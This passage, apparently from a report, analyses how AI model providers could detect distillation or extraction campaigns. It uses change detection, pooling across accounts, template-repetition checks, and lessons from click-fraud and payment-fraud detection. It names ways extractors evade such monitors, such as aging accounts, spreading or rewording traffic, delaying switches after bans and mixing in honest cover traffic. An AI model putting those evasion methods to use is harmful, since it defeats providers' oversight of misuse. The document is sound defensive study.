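Here x_t is the number of requests on day t, m is the account's normal daily average, and k is an allowance for small fluctuations. The sum S starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. On days with fewer than m + k requests, S falls, but never below zero, so a quiet month can't offset high volume later.

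Suppose an account normally sends 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 20, and its average then rises to 120. A common choice is to set the slack at half the increase one wants to catch, here 10, and the alarm height at five standard deviations, here 100. Each day then adds the excess over 110:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
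| Requests | 90 | 118 | 125 | 109 | 131 | 122 | 117 | 128 | 121 | 124 |
| S | 0 | 8 | 23 | 22 | 43 | 55 | 62 | 80 | 91 | 105 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 10. A fixed limit of 160 requests a day, three standard deviations above normal, would have raised none. If the daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, CUSUM takes about 10 days on average to detect this increase, while the fixed limit takes about 44. CUSUM also raises slightly fewer false alarms, roughly one per account every 930 days, compared with one every 740 days for the fixed limit. A provider that watches 100,000 accounts would still get more than 100 false alarms a day, so an alarm only justifies a closer look at the account.

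CUSUM detects changes in usage, which limits its value against extraction. An account opened for a campaign may extract from its first day, leaving no earlier normal usage to compare against. The provider then has to take m from similar customers, whose usage differs much more between customers than one customer's does from day to day. Growing businesses will also set off the alarm, since their usage rises and stays up.

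### How little each account has to send

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February show how small the traffic per account can be. Their 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 667 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the activity lasted, but 667 exchanges would be 22 a day over one month or about 7 a day over three. According to Reuters, the campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days, which is about 1,150 per account, or 26 a day. When Moonshot relayed its own customers' requests to Claude, the average was under six a day.

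A programmer with a coding assistant can easily generate 26 exchanges in an hour. Per-account limits would not catch an account averaging that rate unless they were strict enough to also block a large share of the people who use the model for work.

But the average may be misleading, because operators don't necessarily spread their traffic evenly. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said the company used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, each account sent more than 3,400 on average, at least five times the overall figure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller's account that was even busier. It served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

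The choice of defence depends heavily on how the exchanges were distributed across accounts. Suppose that 5% of the 24,000 accounts had produced 80% of the 16 million exchanges. Those 1,200 accounts would have sent over 10,000 each, and the rest about 140 each. A per-account limit might then have stopped most of the campaign while missing 95% of its accounts. Anthropic has the real distribution but did not include it in the February disclosure.

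Rate limits also affect how many accounts an operator needs. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. At 26 exchanges per account per day, that volume would require about 63,000 accounts running every day for three months. Halving the daily rate would double the number of accounts, and the operator would have to buy or register each one and then keep it from being banned.

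### Adding up many accounts

Extra traffic that is too small to notice in one account can be obvious across a group of accounts. Suppose a campaign raises each account's daily volume by 0.2 standard deviations, from 100 requests to 104 in the example above. On any given day, about 42% of ordinary accounts are at least that far above their average, so a single account gives the provider almost no evidence of the campaign.

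The provider can instead express each account's volume as a number of standard deviations above or below normal and add these numbers for a whole group. For n accounts in the campaign, the expected sum is 0.2 × n. The standard deviation of the sum grows more slowly, as √n, because accounts that are above their average by chance partly offset those that are below it. With 400 accounts, the expected sum is 80 and its standard deviation is 20, so the group is 4 standard deviations above normal. This happens by chance about once in 32,000 trials.

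Pooling also speeds up detection. Khilar gives a standard formula, ln(1/α)/D, for the average number of observations the best sequential test needs. α is the permitted false alarm rate, and D measures how much scores during a campaign differ from ordinary scores. For a bell curve shifted by d standard deviations, D equals d²/2. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a shift of 0.2 in one account takes about 230 days to detect. The combined shift of 4 should show up on the first day.

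The calculation assumes that the provider knows each account's normal volume, that the campaign pushes every account in the same direction, and that ordinary accounts vary independently. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because holidays, outages and new models affect many customers at once. If the daily volumes of any two accounts have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 20 to about 45, and the group is only 1.8 standard deviations above normal. Adding more accounts hardly helps, because the group can never be more than 2 standard deviations above normal. A provider can reduce the problem by first subtracting the change common to all similar customers.

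The links between accounts must also be correct and come from evidence other than volume, such as shared payment details. If half of the 400 accounts are unconnected customers, the result drops from 4 standard deviations to 2, and any action against the group would hit 200 innocent accounts. The result is also 2 if the provider has linked only 100 of the campaign's 400 accounts. Grouping accounts because they were all busy on the same day would be worse. The 400 busiest of 10,000 ordinary accounts would be about 43 standard deviations above normal, because the provider picked them for being busy.

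Khilar tested pooling on real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, using the topics of prompts instead of their number. Each internet address counted as one account. In each test week, 50 simulated extractors replaced 50 ordinary accounts. Each sent as many prompts as a typical user, so counting requests would not have exposed them. In the development tests, monitors that checked accounts one at a time detected the campaign in at most 1% of weeks. A monitor that searched for groups of accounts with unusually concentrated topics did far better. In 17 later weeks reserved for the final test, it detected campaigns built from training datasets 86% to 100% of the time, with about 2% false alarms.

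These conditions favoured the monitor, because extractors made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts it watched. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Fifty extractors among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%, so a provider would first have to narrow its customers down to a suspicious subset.

Ordinary users also coordinate without meaning to. Khilar cites students facing the same homework deadline and companies whose scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. This may explain why another pooled test did much worse on real traffic than in its original evaluation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares whole windows of traffic with normal traffic, and reports detecting all traffic that came purely from attackers, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. When Khilar ran this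 test on weeks of real chat, it raised a false alarm in 11.6% of the weeks.

### The volume signals in the September advisory

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring for three kinds of volume: usage that is out of line with the subscription, new accounts that use the maximum from the start, and "enterprise-scale throughput patterns". All three are easy to compute from billing records, but they also flag honest customers.

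A provider can calculate the ratio of what a subscriber's requests would have cost at the API's normal price to what the subscriber pays. If a customer pays $20 a month and receives answers worth $400, the ratio is 20. One would expect high ratios from the shared subscriptions that the agencies describe. However, a programmer using the subscription as advertised could reach the same ratio by leaving a coding assistant running every night to convert an old program to a new language. The ratio is more informative when many accounts have nearly the same one. SecureWorld reports that StepFun spread its sessions evenly over a pool of employee accounts, and such load balancing would push the accounts towards a similar level of use.

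New customers usually try a few requests before they build anything, so maximum use on the first day is unusual and suggests that the software and the list of prompts already existed. But they would also exist already for a research group that opens an account to run a standard evaluation, or a company that moves a finished product from a rival provider. An extraction operator can avoid the signal by letting new accounts age and increasing their use slowly. That requires a stock of idle accounts, and more of them whenever the provider bans some, because the replacements have to take over the lost traffic quickly.

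Enterprise-scale throughput is most suspicious on a plan meant for one person. The innocent explanation is a product launch, where a developer connects an app to a personal account, the app becomes popular over a weekend, and the account starts sending as many requests as a large company. A provider can often check whether this is what happened by offering the customer a business contract, because a real start-up has a product to show and a reason to want higher limits.

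According to SecureWorld, the agencies also describe thousands to millions of queries on a single topic as "far exceeding legitimate use". This is too sweeping, because a company that sorts customer complaints can legitimately send millions of prompts on one subject. SecureWorld warns that behavioural rules may confuse extraction with the activity of a large business customer or a benchmarking project, and can produce both false alarms and missed cases. In Khilar's tests, innocent benchmarking spread over 3 or 10 accounts set off a pooled monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as extraction did.

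### Sudden shifts to another model

A customer can shift requests from one model to another without changing its total volume, as when MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A limit on total requests would not detect this shift. A provider would have to track each model's share of an account's traffic and could apply the cumulative sum test to that share.

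According to SecureWorld, the agencies see the speed of the switch as evidence that MiniMax was watching for releases and had its infrastructure ready. But switching models can be as simple as changing one name in the request, so a fast switch doesn't require much preparation. Many honest customers also switch on the first day. Evaluators want to publish quickly, and a coding tool may make the new model its default, moving thousands of users at once.

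The shift is stronger evidence about a group of accounts than about a single account. Suppose 10% of comparable customers try a new model on its first day. Among 400 unrelated accounts, the provider should expect about 40 to do so, with a standard deviation of 6. If 200 of them switch within the same few hours, they probably have something in common, which may be an operator or just a piece of software. The provider can check whether software explains the switch by looking at how other users of that software behaved. Anthropic described MiniMax's switch as part of a campaign it had identified but did not say that the switch led to the discovery, so there is no public evidence of how well the signal works by itself.

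Bans can produce similar shifts. The agencies report that some operators automatically move to another access route when a provider blocks one. If a provider closes 50 accounts and 50 others take up nearly the same volume within the hour, the timing connects the two groups. An operator can make the connection less clear by waiting a few days, but it loses the data it would have collected in that time. If the traffic moves to a different cloud platform, the first provider sees only that it has stopped.

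## Click-fraud filtering, where intent cannot be observed

A model provider can tell from request counts that an account is unusual, but not what the customer wants the answers for. Advertising networks have had much the same problem since they began charging by the click.

### How pay-per-click advertising works

An accounting firm might offer an advertising network up to $10 for each click on its ad by someone who has searched for "tax return". The network shows the ad on its own search pages and on the sites of publishers, who own websites and apps and rent out ad space. When a visitor clicks, the browser contacts the network, which records the click, sends the browser on to the advertiser's site and then charges the advertiser. If the click came from a publisher's site, the publisher typically gets about 70% of the charge, according to Dave, Guha and Zhang in *Measuring and Fingerprinting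 Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (2012).

Suppose a publisher pays a student to click on the accounting firm's ad. The student uses a genuine browser on a home connection and pauses naturally before clicking. The network's record of this click can match the record of a click by someone who needs an accountant in every field. The two may differ only later, if the interested person buys something or signs up. Advertisers call this a conversion, and it is the best available evidence that a click was valid. But most valid clicks never lead to a conversion, and some conversions come days later.

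### A definition that rests on intent

In February 2005 Lane's Gifts and Collectibles, an Arkansas gift shop, sued Google and other companies for charging advertisers for clicks that did not come from consumers (Boulton, *Gift Shop Takes Google For $90M*, 2006). Google agreed to a $90 million settlement that let an outside expert examine its detection methods (KDnuggets, *Tuzhilin Report on Google Click Fraud is available*, 2006). The expert, New York University professor Alexander Tuzhilin, visited Google three times and interviewed more than a dozen employees. He judged the company's efforts "reasonable" in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*.

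His analysis of why the task is hard has outlasted that verdict. Google defined invalid clicks as those generated by prohibited means and intended to inflate the count, but a log file does not record intent. If someone clicks on an ad, leaves, and soon clicks on it again, they may be a careful shopper or a fraudster. A second click after a quarter of a second can't reflect a new decision, so Tuzhilin considered it invalid, although the person may simply be in the habit of double-clicking. A second click after ten seconds could be comparison shopping. The network has to choose a cutoff between the two, which the definition does not specify. Google charged for double-clicks until March 2005, and stopping cost it a "noticeable" amount of revenue.

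In practice, a network defines invalid clicks operationally, as those that a certain procedure marks as invalid. The procedure may be a set of rules, a test for departures from normal activity, or a classifier trained on known cases. Fraudsters will adapt to the procedure if the network publishes it, but advertisers can't check or dispute their bills if the network keeps it secret. Tuzhilin called this dilemma the "Fundamental Problem" of pay-per-click advertising. He saw two partial remedies. Advertisers could trust the network, even though it earns money from the invalid clicks it misses, or independent auditors could examine the records.

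A model provider faces the same dilemma when it bans a paying customer because of indirect signs of extraction. Suppose it tells a banned company that 40 accounts shared a payment card and a prompt template. An honest company can explain that the accounts belong to one of its departments, but an extractor learns to vary the cards and templates. If the provider gives no reason, the honest company doesn't know what to explain.

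Google also gave publishers no meaningful explanation when it closed their accounts. It rarely reinstated publishers on appeal. Tuzhilin took this as some evidence that the closures were correct, but conceded that Google might just be defensive. A low success rate on appeal is weak evidence when publishers don't know what they did wrong. An auditor who could compare a sample of closures with the confidential rules would provide better evidence.

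### Filters, reviews and refunds

Google's system in 2006 worked in stages, and most of them have a possible counterpart for a model API.

| Stage | What Google did | Possible counterpart for a model API |
|---|---|---|
| Online filters | Marked clicks as invalid soon after they arrived and did not charge for them | Blocking known bad cards and addresses at once |
| Automated offline analysis | Searched longer periods for complex patterns, alerted staff, and warned or removed publishers | Linking accounts over several weeks |
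| Manual review | Compared suspicious activity with normal behaviour | Checking the customer's business and a sample of prompts |
| Refund | Credited advertisers for invalid clicks found later | None, because the provider can't take its answers back |

The online filters had to keep pace with the incoming clicks, and most were surprisingly simple. Google had three in 2002 and added more over time. By 2006 new filters contributed little. The older filters were already catching 97% to 98% of the clicks that one newly introduced filter could detect.

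The offline alerts could use more sensitive thresholds because a person reviewed each case before Google acted. The filters missed a partly coordinated attack on an advertiser from several addresses, but one of the alerts caught it. When reviewers couldn't decide whether clicks were valid, Google credited the advertiser. It warned publishers if the evidence against them was unclear, and removed them if the activity continued. After removing a publisher, it refunded all clicks from that site over a certain period, including the valid ones.

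Tuzhilin hypothesized that simple filters worked because most attacks were simple. The figures would look the same if Google had missed much sophisticated fraud, since clicks that no stage detected would not appear in them. Google could not calculate its error rates because it didn't know which clicks were truly invalid. Tuzhilin thought Google could have built a test sample, though with difficulty, and wrote that the indirect evidence would not satisfy him as a scientist.

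He accepted a system that learned from missed attacks because Google could repay the advertisers afterwards, but he considered it unacceptable where the damage is irreversible. Extraction is closer to that case, since closing an account does not remove the answers from the extractor's computers. Late detection still helps, because a campaign stopped halfway collects only about half of its intended data.

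### Counting repeated clicks

One useful filter detects visitors who click on the same ad repeatedly within a day. The network has to store all the earlier clicks to recognise a repeat, and searching a long list for every new click is slow. *Duplicate Detection in Click Streams* (Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2005) solves this with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items have already appeared.

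The filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. When a click arrives, several hash functions each convert its identifier, which combines the ad and the visitor's cookie, into a position in the row. If any of those positions holds a 0, the click is new, and the program sets them all to 1. If they all hold 1, the program treats the click as a duplicate. A real duplicate always leads to the same positions, so the filter never misses one. But a new click can look like a duplicate if earlier clicks happen to have set all its positions to 1. With d hash functions, n different clicks and M bits, the probability of this is about

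(1 − e^(−dn/M))^d

With the best choice of d, the error rate is 1% at 9.6 bits per click and 0.046% at 16 bits.

Metwally and colleagues tested the method on 5,583,301 clicks that the advertising company Commission Junction had recorded on 30 August 2004. More than a quarter were duplicates. The two most frequent identifiers appeared 10,781 and 4,487 times, and the researchers report that both were fraudulent. With ten hash functions, the filter wrongly marked about 0.01% of the new clicks as duplicates. It needed about 7 megabytes of memory, whereas a list of the identifiers would have taken about 260.

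This error rate measures how well the filter finds duplicate clicks, not fraud. Fraud detection depends more on how the network decides that two clicks came from the same visitor. The researchers first used internet addresses, but thousands of computers can share one address, so they switched to cookies. But a fraudster's script can delete its cookie before each click. Metwally and colleagues proposed catching such scripts by looking for addresses that keep receiving new cookies.

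On a model API, the equivalent of a repeated click is a repeated prompt template. Comparing whole prompts would miss the repetition if the customer changed even one word. The provider could instead divide each prompt into overlapping five-word sequences and check whether each has appeared before. If a 150-word template precedes a 50-word question, 146 of the prompt's 196 sequences come entirely from the template, so about three quarters would recur in every prompt. The provider would also have to count how many accounts sent each sequence, since a Bloom filter records only that it has appeared. These counts should reveal the pattern Anthropic described, in which variations of one prompt arrive from hundreds of accounts.

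Honest customers also share templates. Every copy of a coding assistant may begin its requests with the same long instructions, so the provider would have to recognise popular software and exclude its text. An extractor could avoid the check by having a cheap model reword the template for each request. The provider could compare meanings instead of words, but it would then group together more honest customers who have similar tasks.

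### How well do verification firms detect bots?

Advertisers can pay outside firms to check whether their ads reach people. The Media Rating Council, an industry accreditation body, divides the invalid traffic these firms look for into two categories, based on how hard it is to detect rather than how much harm it does. Firms can find general invalid traffic, such as crawlers that identify themselves, with lists and routine checks. Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic, such as bots that pose as people, requires advanced analysis, several kinds of evidence or substantial human work.

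A model provider could divide the work the same way, running simple checks first and leaving the remainder to investigators, but it could not use the industry's lists, which flag programs in data centres as suspicious.

Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025, tested the industry largely on the easier category. Adalytics, which analyses advertising data for brands, obtained records from three web crawlers that had visited more than two million websites over seven years. The crawlers served purposes such as research and security and did not attempt fraud. Because only bots had produced the records, any verdict of "human" was a mistake. When bots identified themselves as bots, a tool from the verification firm Integral Ad Science still labelled 17% of their page views as valid human traffic. When they did not, the figure was 77%. Adalytics also found that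 bots had received ads from brands that appeared to be paying to avoid bots.

The verification firm DoubleVerify rejected the report as inaccurate in *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report*. It distinguished blocking bots before an ad is bought from detecting them, and accused Adalytics of promoting its own services. According to Campaign Asia, DoubleVerify said it removes sophisticated invalid traffic before the bid and general invalid traffic after it, and denied that advertisers pay for general invalid traffic. Adalytics had cited clients' log files and invoices as evidence that advertisers did pay for it.

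Showing that a bot was served an ad doesn't settle the billing dispute, since a later correction could have removed the charge. But DoubleVerify's distinction does not explain why another firm's tool labelled bots as human. Some had suggested that firms deliberately served ads to known bots to train their systems, but several people in the industry told AdExchanger that this was not enough to explain more than three years of missed bots. These findings, and the bought-traffic experiment in which two commercial detectors caught only about half of the bots, are a good reason for a model provider to test any detector on traffic of known origin.

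### Estimating fraud with decoy ads

Adalytics could recognise mistakes because it knew that its traffic came from bots. An advertiser can get similar evidence about live traffic by placing an ad that no interested person should want to click. Haddadi (2010), in *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads*, proposed mixing such ads with ordinary ones. For example, people searching for trips to Asia might see an ad about internet routing. A visitor who clicks on many bluff ads is probably a program or a hired clicker who doesn't read them.

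Haddadi's trial was too small to confirm this. In three weeks, the ordinary ad received 2 clicks from 264 views, and the decoy received none from 140. If the decoy had been as attractive as the ordinary ad, the chance of no clicks would still have been about one in three.

Dave, Guha and Zhang extended the idea to estimate the fraudulent share of clicks. They paired each real ad with a control ad that had the same keywords and budget, but whose text was five random words. Some people who clicked went straight to the advertiser's page. Others first had to wait five seconds or click on a link, which should discourage uninterested visitors more than interested ones. The researchers also chose an action to count as proof of interest. A purchase would have been best, but their sites sold nothing, so they usually accepted five seconds on the page and one mouse movement.

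Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 visitors who go straight to the page, 120 show proof of interest. When the ad uses the extra step and gets the same number of views, 300 visitors complete the step, and 60 of them show proof. The control ad, with equally many views, sends 60 visitors through the extra step. Nobody should be interested in random words, so about 60 of the real ad's 300 visitors were probably not interested either, which leaves 240 genuine ones. One in four genuine visitors therefore shows proof. If the same is true of those who went straight to the page, the 120 who showed proof represent 480 genuine visitors, and the other 52% of the clicks were worthless. As a formula:

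genuine share = G₁ × (L − C) / (N × G₂) = 120 × (300 − 60) / (1,000 × 60) = 0.48

N is the number of direct visitors, and L is the number who complete the extra step. G₁ and G₂ are the numbers of visitors in those two groups who show proof of interest. C is the number who arrive from the control ad, adjusted to the same number of views.

The researchers ran 216 ads on ten networks and received 85,000 clicks, of which the networks charged for 17,000. The researchers' estimates for the large search networks mostly agreed with the share of clicks that those networks charged for. This supports the method only if those networks' filters were accurate, as the researchers assumed. Mobile networks looked much worse. One charged for more than a third of its clicks, although over 95% of the visitors left within a second. On another, people clicked on the nonsense ad about as often as on the real one.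 But each mobile estimate was based on fewer than 20 visitors who showed interest, and the method needs about 25 for stable results.

Fraudsters can also fake the proof of interest. In a later experiment, Dave, Guha and Zhang (*ViceROI*, 2013) linked a decoy ad to a form that asked for nonsense such as a "mobile pen number". The form received 734 submissions in 26 days. More than half came through two sites whose malware waited 60 to 160 seconds and then submitted the form empty.

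To use this method, a model provider would need an action that honest customers take fairly often and extractors seldom do. Signing an annual contract might qualify, as might reporting a wrong answer to the support desk. An extractor could do either from a few accounts, but doing so from thousands would be expensive. The content of requests is weaker evidence. A programmer's next message often contains the result of running the model's code, which someone collecting single answers would not need to send. But an extractor who wants to train a coding agent would run the code too, and a relay passes on real customers' follow-up messages.

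An identity check for randomly chosen new accounts could serve as the extra step. The control ad is harder to replace, because the provider would need to offer something that attracts extractors and almost nobody else. It might list a new model with no description and see which accounts send it large volumes of work. Few businesses would move their work to an unknown model, but a program that watches for new releases might do so automatically. Hobbyists and evaluators would also try it, and operators would soon learn to wait. If the provider could correct for both, it could estimate the total share of extraction, including campaigns it had not detected, but it could not identify the accounts responsible.

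### Looking for fraud through its profits

ViceROI, the detector Dave and colleagues presented in 2013, flags publishers whose income per user is abnormally high. The researchers wanted a method that would still work after it was published, so they looked for something fraudsters couldn't easily change. The TDL4 botnet, a network of infected computers, had clicked only once a day per address and used real browsers, which defeated both volume limits and browser checks. But fraudsters risk prosecution, so they need to earn more than honest publishers to make fraud worthwhile. The market sets the price of bots and hired clickers, so the extra profit has to come from more clicks per user or more expensive clicks.

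For each publisher, the program totals the revenue from each user, takes the logarithm, sorts the results and records 100 evenly spaced points of this distribution. The baseline is the average of the same points across a group of trusted publishers. The program flags a publisher if the absolute differences between its points and the baseline add up to more than a threshold. The network can then stop charging for clicks from users in the abnormal part of the distribution. A simple average of revenue per user would be easier to fool, because a fraudster could lower it by mixing real visitors with bots.

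Dave and colleagues tested ViceROI on three weeks of data from a large advertising network, covering millions of clicks. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it caught 23.6% of the click fraud with a precision of 88.3%. Only one of the network's nearly 100 existing filters did better on a combined ranking of accuracy and volume, and that filter targeted one specific attack. They had no perfect record of which clicks were fraudulent, so they used the network's own labels, supplemented by decoy ads. They also examined about 100 websites linked to flagged publishers and found at least six kinds of fraud and no obvious false positives, though they could not fully explain how several of the sites operated.

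The precision depends on how common fraud is. The published rates imply that about 14% of the traffic in the test was fraudulent. If only one API account in 1,000 belonged to an extractor, 95% of the accounts flagged by a detector with the same error rates would be false positives. A false positive costs an advertising network the price of a click, but it could cut an API customer off from a service their business depends on.

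Applying the idea to extraction is harder because the provider doesn't see the profit. An advertising network pays the fraudster, so it knows the fraudster's income. A model provider sees only what the extractor spends, while the benefit appears later in another company's model. The provider can still ask whether the spending would make sense if the customer weren't training a model. Suppose a customer sends 10,000 maths problems with published solutions and requests eight answers to each, at 5,000 tokens per answer. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, this costs $10,000, compared with $1,250 for one answer to each. Someone who only wanted the solutions would have little reason to buy the other seven answers, whereas varied solutions to checkable problems are useful training data. Evaluators also buy repeated answers, but they tend to reuse the same questions for each new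 model, while an extractor keeps needing new ones.

ViceROI's comparison of whole distributions may be more useful for groups of accounts. A provider could treat a reseller or sign-up channel as the publisher and its accounts as the users, and compare the distribution of their usage per dollar with that of trusted customers. A pool that spreads its load evenly across accounts would stand out because its distribution would be unusually narrow.

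Dave and colleagues simulated two ways to evade ViceROI. A fraudster could make honest traffic about half of the total, or use roughly 100 times as many bots for the same revenue, which could reduce profits by up to 99%. For extraction, the first method is much cheaper, because transfer stations already carry requests from ordinary paying customers, so their cover traffic brings in money. The second method would require many more accounts, which would hurt a reseller with thin margins. A laboratory might still pay for them if the answers cost less than producing similar training data itself, because it doesn't need to profit from each account.

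## Payment fraud scoring, its labels and its errors

Chargebacks give card companies feedback that advertising networks mostly lack. Payment firms use them as labels, or records of which past transactions were fraudulent, to train their detectors and measure how often the detectors are wrong. A model provider can use much of the same method, but it has to get its labels from another source.

### From purchase to chargeback

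Suppose a thief buys a stolen card number and uses it to order a $600 television. Stolen numbers tend to cost between $5 and $20, according to Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe the layers of control that such an order has to pass, based on the system of a company they worked with.

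A payment fraud system first checks that the card is active and that the purchase is within its limits. It then applies strict rules that refuse obvious frauds. Next, it computes features, which are numbers that describe the payment and compare it with the card's history, such as the cardholder's average spending, the number of purchases that day, and whether the buyer's internet address is in the country where the card was issued. A model trained on earlier payments combines the features into a score, and the system compares the score with a threshold to reach a decision. Stripe's *How we built it* describes a model that assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds.

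Some firms use two thresholds. They approve payments that score below the lower one, block those that score above the higher one and send the rest to an analyst. Deng (2026) analyses this arrangement in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the model scores payments that have already gone through, and investigators phone the owners of the riskiest cards. Blocking a card at that point is too late to stop the payment that was scored, but it prevents further purchases.

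If a fraudulent order passes every layer, the firm learns of it only when the cardholder finds it on a statement and disputes it. The resulting chargeback labels the payment as fraud. Payments that nobody disputes, including frauds the cardholder overlooked, count as genuine after a waiting period. Manapat's team waited 60 days, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes 120 days or more as common. The labelled payments become training data for the next version of the model.

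### Rare fraud, late labels and drift

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had records of more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. A model that labelled every payment genuine would be 99.8% accurate but detect no fraud. To help their model detect the rare frauds, the researchers trained each of its 100 decision trees on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments.

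Training a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments makes its scores too high, because fraud is much rarer in practice. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a correction. For a model trained this way, it multiplies the odds given by the score by the true odds of fraud among all payments. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.002/0.998, or about 0.018, which gives the payment a 1.8% chance of being fraudulent. The correction assumes that the frauds in the training data resemble those the model scores later.

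Investigators' phone calls give labels within a day, but only for a few very suspicious cards. The other labels arrive later. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed a delay of one week in their experiment, whereas most earlier research had unrealistically assumed that every label was available the next day. They trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, then averaged the models' scores.

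The tests assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. With the averaged scores, about 37 of those cards were fraudulent in the 2014–2015 data, compared with 25 when a single model learned from all the labels together. Even a model given correct labels for every payment of the previous week found only 30. The averaged scores probably did better because investigators' labels come from the kind of suspicious case that the model has to rank. But a model trained only on those labels was the worst at ranking payments in general. For an AI model provider, this suggests that reviews of suspicious accounts can improve the next day's alerts but give a distorted picture of the whole customer base.

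Late labels do the most harm when behaviour changes, which statisticians call drift. For example, cardholders shop differently at Christmas, and thieves try new methods. The researchers created a sudden change by joining data from months that were far apart. The share of fraudulent cards among those checked then fell by 7.7% with the averaged scores and by 12.5% with a model that used only delayed labels.

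Real changes can be much larger. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, report monthly results for the online marketplace eBay. With its threshold set to catch 80% of fraud by value, eBay's existing model fell from 61% precision in April 2026 to 19% in May, also measured by value. A provider that tested a detector in one month could therefore badly misjudge its precision in the next.

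### Payments whose outcome nobody sees

A firm that blocks a payment never finds out whether it was fraudulent, because the cardholder has no charge to dispute. Manapat described how this gap made a retrained model worse at Stripe. The company trained its first model on payments from 2013 and blocked every payment that scored above 50. A year later it trained a second model with the same features and method on newer data, and this one performed clearly worse, both in tests and in use.

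The old model had been blocking the frauds that were easiest to recognise, so they were missing from the new model's training data. Manapat accepted that thieves also adapt, but said this did not explain such a large drop. Blocking can leave most of a firm's traffic without labels. Qu and colleagues used training data with 3.91 million unlabelled blocked payments and 2.06 million labelled approved ones.

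When a fraud model's own decisions determine which labels exist, its measured error rate is biased, and waiting longer doesn't help. This is worse than an ordinary delay. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that labels arriving late for reasons unrelated to the model or the outcome only make the measured error rate out of date.

Stripe's remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked, and to count each one 20 times so that it also represented 19 similar blocked payments. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. That implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000, so the model's precision is 80%. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and get through, so the model catches 80,000 of about 90,000 frauds,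 or 89%.

To learn this, the firm accepts some fraud on purpose. It can learn more from the same fraud losses by letting through many payments that score just above the threshold, where it is least certain, and almost none of those near 100. It then weights each payment it lets through by one divided by that payment's chance of getting through.

The weights work because the firm chose the payments at random and knows the probabilities. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried similar weights on the investigators' labels, and the number of fraudulent cards among the 100 fell from 32 to 26. Investigators had checked the most suspicious cards first, so the cards most likely to be fraudulent got the lowest weights. Insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can also form mistaken ideas about what fraud looks like, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025).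 The paper proposes choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones.

Qu and colleagues tried to learn from blocked payments without letting any through. They had a language model write the reward function used to train their blocking policy, and gave it 14 pieces of evidence about each blocked payment. The resulting function relied mainly on the score from eBay's newest fraud model, so training in effect used that score as the true outcome of each blocked payment. When set to catch 80% of fraud by value, the policy had a precision of 55% over four later months, compared with 50% for a policy trained only on labelled payments and 47% for eBay's existing model. But precision can be calculated only for payments whose outcome is known, so these figures don't show whether the policy was right about the blocked ones.

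Even the results of random checks go out of date. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fast fraud can change, no procedure can guarantee the current error rate of automatic decisions. Deng compares two hypothetical cases with identical records up to today, where the payments the system is about to approve are all genuine in one case and all fraudulent in the other. The system has the same information in both, so it makes the same decisions. A firm therefore has to state how much change it is assuming and repeat the checks often enough for that assumption to be reasonable.

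### Models that learn from unlabelled payments

Because labels are scarce and arrive late, payment companies have begun to train large models on unlabeled payment histories. These payment foundation models first learn general patterns, for example by matching the early part of a card's history with what happened next. The company then adapts them to a specific task with a smaller set of labels. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a model that Visa trained and tested on about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders. The paper reports results only on historical data.

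Ant International, a payment company based in Singapore, has tested such a model on live traffic. The company randomly assigned payments to the new model or to one of two older ones (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*). For the first eight weeks the models scored payments without blocking any, which avoided the problem of missing labels because the outcomes became known. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored as riskiest included 29.8% of the bad ones, compared with 7.4% for the company's older model based on decision trees.

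The models then made real decisions for ten weeks. The chargeback rate under the new model was 28% lower than under the older one. The company counted chargebacks only until 25 October, 11 days after the trial ended, so many late disputes were missing. The cut-off was the same for every model, which makes the comparison more reliable than the absolute rates. All these figures are the company's own. The new model still missed 70% of the bad payments at that alert budget.

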